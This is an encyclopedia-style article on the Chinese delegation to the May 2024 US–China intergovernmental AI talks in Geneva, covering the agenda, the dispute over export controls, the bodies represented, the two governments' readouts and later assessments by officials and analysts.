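# The Chinese delegation to the May 2024 US–China AI talks in Geneva

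## How the Geneva talks were arranged and what was on the agenda

The Chinese and US governments held their first official talks devoted to artificial intelligence (AI) in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Chinese texts call them the first meeting of the China–US intergovernmental dialogue on AI, or the Geneva dialogue for short. Yang Tao of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) led a delegation from six state and Party bodies. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) names two leaders on the US side: Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates security policy, and Seth Center of the State Department. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, noted in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that these were mid-level officials and that neither government expected tangible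 results.

The talks were private, and each government published its own summary, or readout, afterwards. Before the meeting, US officials briefed reporters by telephone on condition of anonymity, and much of the advance news coverage relies on that one call. American plans for the day are therefore better documented than Chinese plans, for which the main evidence is official texts and analysts' judgments.

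### Chips, principles and unofficial channels

Export controls were the main dispute between the two countries over AI. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy or manufacture the high-end chips that AI developers need. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes how the department tightened these rules on 17 October 2023. A chip now fell under the controls if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new limit on "performance density", which the department added to stop manufacturers from designing around the first. Companies headquartered in China also needed a licence for controlled chips, even if their subsidiaries bought them in other countries. The department justified the controls by saying that advanced AI could speed up military decisions, planning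 and logistics, and could be used in electronic warfare.

By the spring of 2024, the controls looked likely to spread from chips to software. In *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, Martina and Hunnicutt mentioned a Reuters report that the Biden administration planned to keep China and Russia from obtaining the proprietary models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

China had set out a position on both AI safety and access to technology in October 2023, before the two governments agreed to hold talks. According to the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), President Xi Jinping announced the initiative in a speech to the Belt and Road Forum on 18 October, a day after the new chip rules. The MFA's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says that AI should always remain under human control, that governments should test systems according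 to their level of risk, and that major countries should be prudent about military uses. These proposals would have been familiar to Western safety officials. The initiative also says that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It does not name the United States, but the chip controls are the obvious target. It also supports discussions within the United Nations on a new international institution to govern AI.

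Before May 2024, the two countries had no channel in which officials could speak for their governments on AI, but their experts had been meeting for years. Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1 and talks among unofficial representatives Track 2; China-US Focus, an online journal, also uses Track 1.5 for meetings that mix the two. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing had run a Track 2 dialogue on AI in national security for about five years, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. In July and October 2023, staff of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and of the AI developer Cohere held unofficial meetings in Geneva with experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state institutions. A participant said that the organisers had first briefed White House, British and Chinese officials, according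 to a Financial Times story summarised in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. Another Track 2 group met in Thailand at about the same time as the official Geneva talks in May 2024, as DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported.

### From Woodside to the announcements of May

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. Chinese texts call the results of the meeting the San Francisco consensus or the San Francisco vision. The two governments described the AI commitment differently from the first day. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the commitment includes the purpose of the talks, which is to address "the risks of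 advanced AI systems" and make AI safer. The MFA's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the talks alongside a counternarcotics working group, among areas where the presidents agreed to "promote and strengthen dialogue and cooperation". The Chinese text does not mention AI risk or safety. It describes Biden as ready to strengthen cooperation with China on AI, which the American text does not.

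Both readouts also record the dispute over technology. The Chinese readout says Xi complained of export controls, investment screening and sanctions, and asked Biden to take "tangible steps" to lift the sanctions. According to the American readout, Biden said the United States would continue to prevent its advanced technology from being used against its own security. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* concluded from this mismatch that the two governments had not agreed on the problem they were going to discuss, and that without common objectives they risked creating another forum for airing grievances.

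Chinese preparations became partly visible within days. At a seminar in Beijing that month, officials said that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) would discuss AI exchanges with the US side. MIIT official Liu Bochao hoped that research institutes and companies in both countries would cooperate, and he invited American multinationals to build AI institutes with Chinese partners. He put development first, asking how countries could govern AI jointly if barriers and mistrust already hindered its development, as Global Times' *China-proposed Global AI Governance Initiative receives positive feedback* (2023) reported.

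In January 2024 the Tsinghua researchers Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng published a more detailed list of topics, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington translated as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. They proposed that the governments share their experience of regulating AI at home, compare methods for identifying AI-generated video and text, work together against crime and terrorism, and avoid misusing export controls. They thought warnings that superintelligent AI might destroy humanity were coloured by science fiction, but that the two countries should still address public worry about loss of control. Wang and Zhu did not speak for the government, but their list shows that export controls fitted naturally into a Chinese idea of an AI dialogue, as one topic of cooperation among several.

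The first firm step came in Bangkok on 26 and 27 January 2024, when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang Yi for about twelve hours. Wang is China's foreign minister and also heads the Central Foreign Affairs Office, the Communist Party office that coordinates foreign policy above the ministries. The MFA's *Wang Yi Holds Meetings with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) lists an agreement to hold the first AI meeting "this spring". In the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Foreign Minister Wang* (2024), a US official said the administration expected a meeting in the spring but had no date. The official also restated the US policy of a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow band of the most advanced technologies. Wang told Sullivan that no country should stretch the idea of security so far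 that it holds back the development of others.

Biden and Xi discussed the subject again by phone on 2 April, and again the two accounts differ. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Call with President Xi Jinping* (2024) refers to "talks to address AI-related risks". Pekingnology's *President Xi Jinping Speaks with U.S. President Joe Biden on the Phone* reproduces the Chinese text, which has "dialogue and cooperation" on AI, counternarcotics and climate. Xi also told Biden that American measures against Chinese technology were not "de-risking" but creating risks.

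Secretary of State Antony Blinken then visited Beijing, and on 26 April the two sides made the plan public. Blinken said the talks would take place "in the coming weeks" and would cover "risks and safety concerns around advanced AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China to launch AI dialogue 'in the coming weeks'*. China presented the meeting as part of a "five-point consensus" between Wang and Blinken, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach five-point consensus at Beijing meeting* (2024). In the third point, the two sides announced the AI dialogue together with consultations on Asia-Pacific and maritime affairs, and in another they promised further cooperation on AI.

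News reports disagree on when the governments decided to hold the talks. Martina and Hunnicutt reported that they agreed in Beijing in April. NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence as officials express concerns* (2024) reports that, according to US officials, Sullivan and Wang decided in January to hold the talks in the spring. The readouts support the earlier date. By the time Blinken reached Beijing, only the date and agenda remained to be settled, and officials had been working these out in a series of discussions since Woodside.

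### The agenda as each side announced it

Both governments confirmed the meeting on 13 May, the day before it took place. The White House said the two sides would exchange views on how they "understand and seek to address the risks of advanced AI systems". China's foreign ministry announced a broader agenda, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024): the technological risks of AI, global governance, and "other issues of respective concern".

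The two sides' agendas were closer than their announcements suggest. Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* reports that, according to American officials, the two sides would also exchange views on international governance, explain how each dealt with AI risks at home, and discuss what each meant by "risk" and "safety". Keaten's (2024) Associated Press report, *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence*, says the US side planned to describe the voluntary commitments it had obtained from leading AI companies and the safety tests it required. The difference in emphasis still mattered, because "advanced AI systems" suggests frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and American companies then led in building them. China already had a published programme on "global governance", which concerns who writes the rules and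 whether developing countries have a say.

The phrase "other issues of respective concern" let each side raise a complaint without the other having to accept it as a shared topic. The two sides probably negotiated this wording, since the Chinese announcement introduces the list of topics with "as agreed by the two sides", and a US official told reporters that the talks were a chance to communicate "respective areas of concern". The Americans were concerned about China's use of AI, above all by its armed forces. Election interference was not formally on the agenda but could come up, an official said in Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024). China's concern was export controls. Both sides seem to have raised complaints, judging by the summaries that Keaten and Chan compared a day after the meeting in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*.

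### What US officials ruled out

The officials spent much of the press call on Friday 10 May lowering expectations. They said they planned no joint statement or "deliverables" (concrete results), and that the talks would not lead to technical collaboration or joint work on frontier research. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* quotes one of them on export controls: "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". Chinese diplomats could protest against the chip rules in Geneva, but they knew in advance that the Americans would not negotiate over them.

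The United States had committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and earlier in May a State Department official had urged China to do the same. Reporters also asked whether this would be a priority in Geneva, and an official answered that he "wouldn't prejudge any specifics at this point". He would not comment on the likelihood of a joint pledge either, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*.

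Experts on China had reasons to doubt that an agreement was near. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, told Han that Chinese policy specialists supported limits on AI in nuclear weapon systems, but that the subject was "politically unappealing" to the leadership. He did not expect the talks to go far into military uses. Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng had also pointed to an obstacle on the American side. When Washington revised its declaration on military AI in November 2023, it removed the passage on human control of nuclear launches, which they attributed to the sensitivity of nuclear forces and the difficulty of inspection. Biden and Xi did endorse human control of nuclear launches when they met in Lima six months after Geneva.

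The U.S. officials were more forthcoming about Chinese military AI. One said China was deploying AI quickly in its civilian, military and national security sectors, in many cases in a way that "undermines both U.S. and allied national security". The U.S. delegation planned to raise this in Geneva, along with the concerns of allies it had consulted beforehand, in what officials called a "unified message".

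### Why each side wanted the meeting

The officials' main argument for talking to a rival was the danger of misunderstanding. "Intense competition requires intense diplomacy to reduce the risk of miscalculation", one of them said, and another recalled that Washington had dealt with competitors on global security before, including the Soviet Union in the Cold War. Their second motive was to gain influence over the rules for AI, which Washington and Beijing were competing to shape. A US official told Han that American proposals would carry more weight with much of the world if the United States was seen to engage seriously with China.

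According to Zhao, Beijing also cared about its reputation and wanted to be seen as a responsible power able to lead in international governance. Zhao thought Beijing also believed it could gain insight and influence from international discussions of AI, even if the United States refused to cooperate on developing the technology. The Institute for China-America Studies, another Washington think tank, had written in April that Beijing would prefer to talk about developing AI together, while Washington cared most about managing high-risk frontier models. Liu's remarks at the Beijing seminar fit that description well.

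Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment and convenes Track 2 dialogues, gave a harsher account two years later in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). He wrote that the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese had brought foreign policy experts "who were motivated to lift export controls". The Chinese texts from Woodside onwards support him on the importance of the controls, since Xi or Wang raised US technology restrictions, or the security case for them, at almost every step. His account is less convincing as a full explanation of why China came, because American officials had said publicly that the controls were not negotiable and Beijing sent a delegation anyway. Zhao's motives, insight and standing, did not depend on American concessions.

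## Whom China sent and what each body does

The Chinese delegation was led by Yang Tao, director-general of the MFA's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, which manages China's day-to-day relations with the United States. He is the only Chinese participant whom either government named. Singer's description of the delegation as foreign policy experts fits Yang, but five other bodies also sent officials, and four of them had a role in AI policy within China.

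### Yang Tao and the North America desk

*The Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs*, an MFA web page from spring 2024, lists Yang as head of the department, with four deputies. The department conducts relations with the countries in its region, makes formal complaints to their governments and coordinates Chinese policy towards them. It also handles interpretation for important diplomatic occasions. The page does not list technology among the department's functions.

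A director-general runs one department and ranks below the ministry's assistant ministers and vice ministers. Yang could present positions Beijing had approved in advance and report American positions back. He could not give orders to the other ministries in his delegation, which have the same rank as the MFA.

The public record of Yang's time in the post mostly concerns repairing relations with Washington. In early June 2023, a few weeks before Blinken visited Beijing, he met Daniel Kritenbrink, the senior US diplomat for East Asia, and Sarah Beran, the NSC's senior director for China and Taiwan. The two Americans received him at the State Department on 31 July, according to Dawn's *US, Chinese officials meet in Washington amid diplomatic thaw* (2023). Yang was still director-general on 15 August 2024, when he met a group of young American politicians, according to the MFA's *Director-General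 of the Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs* (2024). A month later, Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) reported that Cai Wei had replaced him. Cai had been consul-general in Houston when the first Trump administration closed the consulate in 2020. Only one of Yang's four deputies appears on a later MFA staff list, so nearly all of the department's leaders at the time of the Geneva talks have since left those posts.

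Beijing could have put the MFA's Department of Arms Control in charge of the delegation. According to the ministry's *The Department of Arms Control*, the department is responsible for disarmament, non-proliferation, export control and global security, and organises treaty negotiations. Sun Xiaobo was its director-general in spring 2024. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that the country desk led the delegation instead.

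Beijing most likely chose the director-general of the North America desk to lead because it saw the dialogue as one part of its relationship with Washington. The Chinese texts before Geneva had listed AI alongside other bilateral subjects, all of which the desk handles when they concern the United States. The desk also handles complaints about American sanctions, so its director-general had good reason to raise the chip rules in a conversation about AI. Choosing an arms control official would have suggested that China was ready to discuss limits on military AI, including in nuclear forces, a subject Zhao had described as unappealing to the leadership. The choice is weaker evidence of Beijing's view than it seems, though, because the Americans did not put their arms control officials in charge either.

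### Six bodies and about nine people

The White House readout lists all six Chinese bodies but names no Chinese official. The Chinese readout, which Geopolitechs published in the original and in translation, names Yang and says only that the other five bodies "sent people to take part" (派人参加), without giving their ranks. Press coverage after the meeting does not identify the others either. *China-US artificial intelligence talks ‘deep, professional and constructive’*, by Zhuang, Han and Sim, and Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) name only Yang.

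Each side had roughly nine officials in the room, according to The Japan Times (2024). If that figure is right, at least three of the six Chinese bodies sent only one person each.

Reports published before the meeting named fewer bodies. Martina and Hunnicutt mentioned only the MFA and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning body, as did Han. Readers would have expected diplomats and planners but no AI regulators. Both reports drew on the American press call, and the US officials may have known, or chosen to mention, only part of the list.

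The Chinese delegation included four of the seven regulators that had jointly issued interim rules in July 2023 for generative AI services, which produce text, images and other content for the public: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the NDRC, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and MIIT. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in July 2026 by the Center for China Analysis at the Asia Society, an American organisation, describes their responsibilities more fully. It covers the system two years after Geneva, when the NDRC had gained influence over AI, but the main division of work is recognisable in the 2023 rules.

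**The CAC** had the most direct power over AI products. It regulates online content, data and algorithms, and developers of large language models must pass security assessments and file their services with it before offering them to the Chinese public. Zhuang Rongwen, its head since 2018, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, and the agency's first concern with AI is what people read online. Its officials could explain to the Americans how China checks a model before release. Of the agencies in the delegation, the CAC could also most easily have changed those checks, for instance by asking developers to test whether their models would help users with weapons. China had no official framework for AI safety risks until September 2024, when a national standards committee issued one under the CAC's guidance.

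**MIIT** sets industrial policy and technical standards. It could draw on CCID, an affiliated think tank, and on CAICT, a research academy that works on testing and security assessment. Of the six bodies, it was probably the best placed to discuss how the two countries might measure a given risk the same way. It also knew what Chinese companies were building and which chips they lacked.

The **Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST)** funds research and sets innovation policy. Its vice ministers have represented China at international meetings on AI safety, including the November 2023 summit in Britain, where China and the United States both signed a declaration on the risks of AI, so the ministry already knew the terms the Americans used. It would naturally have offered joint research, but US officials had ruled that out before leaving Washington.

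**The NDRC** plans the economy and steers investment, including in data centres. Since 2023 it has also housed the National Data Administration, whose job is to build a national market in data. The Asia Society regards the NDRC as influential but without much technical expertise, and more concerned with infrastructure and chips than with the safety of frontier models. Its presence makes sense if China wanted to talk about AI as a source of growth. NDRC officials could also describe how the American controls were hindering Chinese plans, though neither readout records that they did.

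**The Central Foreign Affairs Office** had no AI programme of its own, but it connected the delegation to the top of the Party. In January 2023, when Qin Gang was foreign minister, Wang Yi directed the office and sat on the Politburo (Li, Wang et al., 2023, *中国开启2023外交新征程,多国领导人计划访华*). By May 2024 Wang was also foreign minister. Officials from the office could tell him directly what the Americans had said and make sure Yang kept to the agreed line.

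A promise on frontier models would have needed the support of several of these bodies and approval from the leaders above them. The foreign ministry spoke for the other agencies at Geneva, but the Asia Society notes that the ministry has neither the rank nor the budget to direct the institutions that run Chinese AI policy.

### Who was not on the list

Neither readout mentions China's defence ministry or the People's Liberation Army, although the US delegation brought complaints about Chinese military AI. The US lists do not mention the Pentagon either. The Chinese army follows the technology through its own channels, including a science and technology commission under the Central Military Commission, and civilian ministries do not supervise the army. Yang could pass the complaints on, but no listed Chinese body could have explained from its own work how the armed forces used AI.

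China's two security ministries were also absent. The Ministry of State Security is the main civilian intelligence service. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, investigates cybercrime and protects critical networks, and it had co-signed the 2023 rules on generative AI. Without the two ministries, the delegation had little operational knowledge of AI-assisted hacking, a danger that became central to the two countries' discussions in 2026.

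The absence of the Ministry of Commerce is more surprising. The ministry administers China's own export controls and handles trade disputes, and US export controls were China's main grievance. If Beijing had expected to bargain over chips in Geneva, it would have had good reason to bring trade officials. It apparently did not, which suggests that the delegation came only to lodge a protest.

No research institute, university or company appears on either government's list. The MFA relies heavily on outside experts to understand AI, including those at the Tsinghua institute led by Xue Lan, whose honorary dean is the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Such experts met Americans in unofficial dialogues. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in a May 2024 dialogue in Thailand, told DefenseScoop that he wanted such discussions of autonomous weapons and nuclear command to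 inform the official talks. The experts could have influenced the Geneva talks only through the briefings they had given beforehand.

### The American delegation

The two governments chose different kinds of officials to lead their delegations. Chhabra was the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Neither was specifically responsible for China, while Yang was responsible for the United States but not for technology. Officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department accompanied Chhabra and Center. One was Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times report.

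Commerce had two different reasons to attend. Its Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the chip controls, so the Chinese delegation could protest to the department responsible for them. Manoj Harjani, in a commentary for RSIS, took China's complaint about American "restrictions and pressure" as a clear reference to Commerce's work. The department also contained the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Biden administration had set up to test advanced models. The White House did not disclose which part of Commerce sent people. Staff from the institute would have strengthened the technical side of the US delegation, while staff from the bureau would have represented a policy that the United States refused to discuss changing. The distinction may have mattered little to Chinese officials, since the same department was offering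 to talk about safety while restricting their supply of chips.

### Did the delegations lack expertise?

The Asia Society's roadmap contains the sharpest criticism of how the two governments staffed the talks. It argues that the channel did not outlast the change of US administration "primarily because it was staffed by generalist diplomatic and NSC channels", and that the governments should have relied on institutions with technical capacity and authority over frontier models. It also describes a broader "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to test advanced models are usually not the people who make policy. Presidents can endorse a dialogue, but turning an exchange of views into agreed tests or thresholds requires institutions that combine technical expertise with policy authority.

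The criticism applies to both countries. It fits poorly with Singer's account, in which the Americans brought technical experts and only the Chinese sent diplomats. Remler's presence and the two leaders' portfolios partly support Singer. But knowing AI policy is different from knowing how to test a model, and the US lists omit the Department of Energy. Its nuclear laboratories had begun classified tests in April 2024 to see whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

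The word "generalist" describes Yang and the Central Foreign Affairs Office well, but not the whole Chinese delegation. The roadmap's account of Geneva mentions only the department that led for China and leaves out the CAC, MIIT and MOST. The Chinese delegation may even have had more authority than the American one. The CAC could keep a generative AI service from the Chinese public, whereas in May 2024 no American agency could stop a company from releasing a model.

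The criticism is stronger on technical capacity. None of the six bodies specialised in evaluating frontier models, and because most of the delegates are unnamed, there is no way to tell whether MIIT sent an engineer or an official who handled foreign visits. But Beijing had few specialists to send. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that work on frontier risks, appeared only in February 2025, as did the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, published its framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025.

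The criticism is also demanding for a first meeting, at which the two governments planned only to exchange views. Officials with instructions from their capitals can do that. Testing specialists would have mattered more at a second or third meeting, once the two sides had agreed on which risks to measure.

Another, simpler explanation for the disappointing conversation is that Beijing did not share the American priorities. Four unnamed attendees, describing the day from the American side, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Sullivan told the newspaper on the record that Chinese officials tended to see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap" and thought extreme risks had little to do with how China was using AI. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote in 2026 that past efforts had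 turned into airings of grievances or been derailed by unrelated disputes. If these accounts are right, a delegation of engineers would have carried much the same instructions as Yang's.

Remler doubted that the Chinese were as indifferent as they appeared. He told the newspaper that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that China had not chosen to lag at the frontier. He was speaking more about the industry in 2026 than about the officials of 2024, but people in Beijing may still have understood the American concerns better than the delegation let on.

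## What the two governments said after the meeting

Both governments published readouts on 15 May 2024, the day after the talks. The American one is a statement by the NSC spokesperson, Adrienne Watson, on the White House website. The Chinese one appeared on the WeChat account of the department that Yang headed, and Geopolitechs reproduced it. The ministry's spokesman does not discuss the talks in the English transcript of his briefing that day, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2024* (2024). Reporters asked him instead about new American tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips, which neither readout mentions.

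| | US statement | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "candid and constructive" | "in-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Subject | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance and other issues of respective concern |
| Account of risk | Each side explained its approach to safety and risk management | Each side explained its view of the risks, its governance measures and its efforts to promote AI in the economy and society |
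| Global governance | A global consensus based on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The UN as the main channel, with a broadly agreed framework and standards |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" |
| Continuing | The United States affirmed the need for open lines of communication | Both sides renewed their commitment to the San Francisco consensus |

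### Where the accounts overlap

Both governments called the discussion constructive and traced it to the Woodside summit. They also reported that each side had explained how it deals with AI risk, and both linked AI to economic development. Diplomats usually use "candid" for a conversation with open disagreement, while "professional" suggests an orderly exchange between knowledgeable officials. Neither readout mentions nuclear weapons or military AI.

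Only the Chinese text contains joint conclusions. According to it, both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities as well as risks and reaffirmed that they would carry out what the two presidents had agreed in San Francisco. The first point is too general to commit either side to anything. The second matters more to Beijing, whose version of the San Francisco consensus was broader than Washington's. Watson's statement contradicts neither point, but she attributed every position in it to the United States alone.

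Translations have blurred parts of the Chinese text. Its list of subjects ends with 各自关切的其他问题, "other issues of respective concern". Geopolitechs translates this as issues of "mutual concern", which makes the complaints sound like a shared topic. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's own English uses "respective" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on May 14, 2024* (2024), where its spokesman announced the subject on the day of the talks. The protest is also stronger in Chinese than "restrictions and pressure" suggests. The second word, 打压, is closer to "suppression", and CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government posted on its English website, uses "repression".

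### Principles and the United Nations

China's delegation told the Americans that AI should be "people-centred" (以人为本) and used for good (智能向善). Both phrases come from the Global AI Governance Initiative and mean that AI should serve human welfare. According to the readout, the technology should also be beneficial, safe and fair. Fairness here probably includes fairness between countries, as it does in the initiative.

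Watson said AI had to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" for people to enjoy its benefits. In American policy, a safe system does not cause serious accidents, a secure one resists theft and tampering, and a trustworthy one behaves as its users have reason to expect. She said the benefits should reach "developing and developed countries alike", a phrase probably meant for listeners outside the talks. Washington and Beijing were competing for support in poorer countries, and American officials had begun to stress what AI could do for development, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

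The two lists of principles are easy to reconcile. Chinese has a single word, 安全, for both safety and security. The governments disagreed more about who should write the rules. China wanted the United Nations to be the "main channel" and offered to coordinate with "the international community, including the US", which makes the United States one participant among many. According to China-US Focus, China prefers the UN in order to keep the US government and American companies from dominating the rules, and to appeal to developing countries that have no leading AI firms. American officials also worked within the UN, but put more effort into the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. Watson referred to a "global consensus" without naming an institution that should produce it.

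### Misuse and restrictions

Watson's charge of misuse was the most pointed remark in the American statement. Keaten and Chan noted in their Associated Press report that she did not say what kind of misuse she meant or who else was responsible. They mentioned China's surveillance system, which uses AI with street cameras and tracks people through their phones, and said some members of Congress feared Beijing could support political deepfakes (fabricated video or audio). They added that China, unlike the United States, had laws against manipulative AI fakery. Military use is the most likely meaning, because US officials had told reporters before the meeting that they would raise it.

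The Chinese protest is equally short. The delegation stated its "solemn position" (严正立场), a stock phrase for a formal objection, on American restrictions "in the field of AI". The chip controls were surely the main grievance, but the wording covers other measures too. Biden had signed an order in August 2023 restricting American investment in Chinese AI. On 8 May, six days before the talks, members of both parties in the House of Representatives proposed a bill to control exports of AI systems, including model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Xu and Yang (2024) reported in *Talks open window for cooperation*, published by the state-run China Daily, that the bill would also have let the Commerce Department stop Americans from working with foreigners on AI systems it considered a security risk. Officials in Washington were also considering licences for cloud computing, which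 would have limited Chinese companies' ability to rent the chips they could not buy.

The two complaints were closely connected because, as The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) pointed out, American fears of Chinese misuse were part of the justification for the export controls. By raising misuse, the US delegation was also defending the controls, and by protesting the controls, China implicitly rejected the idea that it could not be trusted with advanced chips. Each government published its own complaint but not the other side's complaint or reply.

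### Whether to meet again

Neither government announced an agreement or a date for a second meeting. Watson came closest to explaining why the talks should continue when she called open lines of communication "an important part of responsibly managing competition". US officials had made much the same argument before the talks. On this basis, talks could be useful even if the two countries never cooperated. The Chinese text does not mention competition, and its only suggestion of further work is the commitment to the San Francisco consensus.

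Three weeks later, on 6 June, Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said that Washington was interested in continuing the talks. According to an article in China-US Focus, he gave the example that the governments could tell each other how they were aligning frontier models with human values. He also valued the flexibility of American companies' voluntary commitments, though the article suggested that the United States might move closer to China's more regulatory approach.

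### What people involved said later

The talks lasted seven hours and took place in a Geneva hotel. The Japan Times reported nine days later that officials on both sides had stressed that they wanted to prevent catastrophes such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer.

Two years later, the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* gave a gloomier account. Four unnamed attendees told the paper that the Chinese had dismissed runaway AI as academic and that the Americans had arrived with high hopes. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the press call of 10 May 2024, in which US officials promised almost nothing. The officials may have privately hoped for more than they told reporters, or the disappointment may have grown in hindsight. The two newspapers' accounts of the discussion itself are easier to reconcile, because a government can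 fear an accidental nuclear war and still regard the loss of control over AI as speculative.

Jake Sullivan, who had arranged the talks with Wang Yi, has given a more favourable assessment. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) conceded that Geneva produced no significant results, but wrote that both sides had been able to "identify critical areas of risk that required further work", without naming the areas. He told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang Yi had privately accepted that AI required some form of cooperation. He thought they had authorised the talks out of conviction, but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected the process to take a long time. If he is right, the Chinese delegation's reserve may have reflected Beijing's timetable more than indifference to the risks.

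No Chinese participant appears to have published an account of the discussion. Detailed descriptions of what the Chinese delegation said therefore come from the American side, including officials who have an interest in explaining why their initiative achieved so little.

### How analysts interpreted the talks

Many commentators thought the meeting was worthwhile just because it took place. Harjani argued in his RSIS commentary that even an exchange of views was a positive sign when relations were so tense, and that it set a precedent for talks that could reduce miscommunication. Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-America Studies told Xu and Yang that opening a channel was "ground enough" to call the meeting constructive, since AI would require some coordination for a long time. Zhu Rongsheng, the Tsinghua researcher who had proposed topics for the dialogue in January, told them it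 would help each side explain its security concerns and development goals.

This favourable view depended on the talks continuing, and its supporters knew they could easily end. Harjani warned that unrelated disputes could derail them and that a second Trump administration might suspend them. China-US Focus expected the talks to remain limited in scope. It noted that Beijing had declined to sign the American declaration on military AI, which more than 50 other governments supported, and predicted that unofficial dialogues would remain the most productive place to discuss military matters.

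Other supporters wanted different people involved. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, called Geneva a crucial step that required much more collaboration. Xu Yanzi worked at a Washington think tank and Sun Chenghao at Tsinghua. *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, argued more fully that foreign policy and military specialists dominated even the unofficial talks, which narrowed the conversation to geopolitics. Scientists and company engineers could work on safety tests or on detecting deepfakes, and might be less inclined to treat every question as a contest between states. This would be difficult because American officials had already refused technical collaboration, and the bill of 8 May could have made some of it illegal.

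Less hopeful writers saw two governments repeating fixed positions. Gu (2024), in *U.S. and China should have a open-minded AI discussion*, contrasted the American wish for "secure, safe, trustworthy" AI with China's "AI for good" and its support for a larger UN role. Gu concluded that the obstacles to global governance based on US–China cooperation were mostly insurmountable. The contrast is persuasive on the UN but weak on the principles, since each government could have accepted the other's without much trouble. Chinese state media blamed Washington for the lack of progress. On the evening of 15 May, Global Times reported experts' view that China was open to cooperation while American "hegemony" undermined it. The paper published an opinion piece the same evening, *US needs to abandon hypocrisy in AI cooperation with China* (2024). Zhu was milder, but he too said that American "suppression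 and containment" had made the dialogue harder.

Sun Chenghao continued to defend the meeting while acknowledging its limits. In October, Sun and Sun (2024) wrote in *China-US joint efforts can ensure AI helps all* that it had improved understanding but also exposed difficulties arising from different national conditions. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) called it a "cautious but meaningful step" that had made AI a standing item in government dialogue. Calling AI a standing item is generous, since the two governments left Geneva without scheduling a second meeting.

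Singer offered another explanation, that the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI", the Americans about extreme risks and the Chinese about access to technology. China-US Focus supports this, reporting that the Chinese representatives tried to reverse the tightening of American technology controls and proposed joint research and development projects. Neither readout mentions this. Singer also wrote that a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease its controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments, "was rejected in 2024". Neither readout records such an offer, and he did not say who made it.

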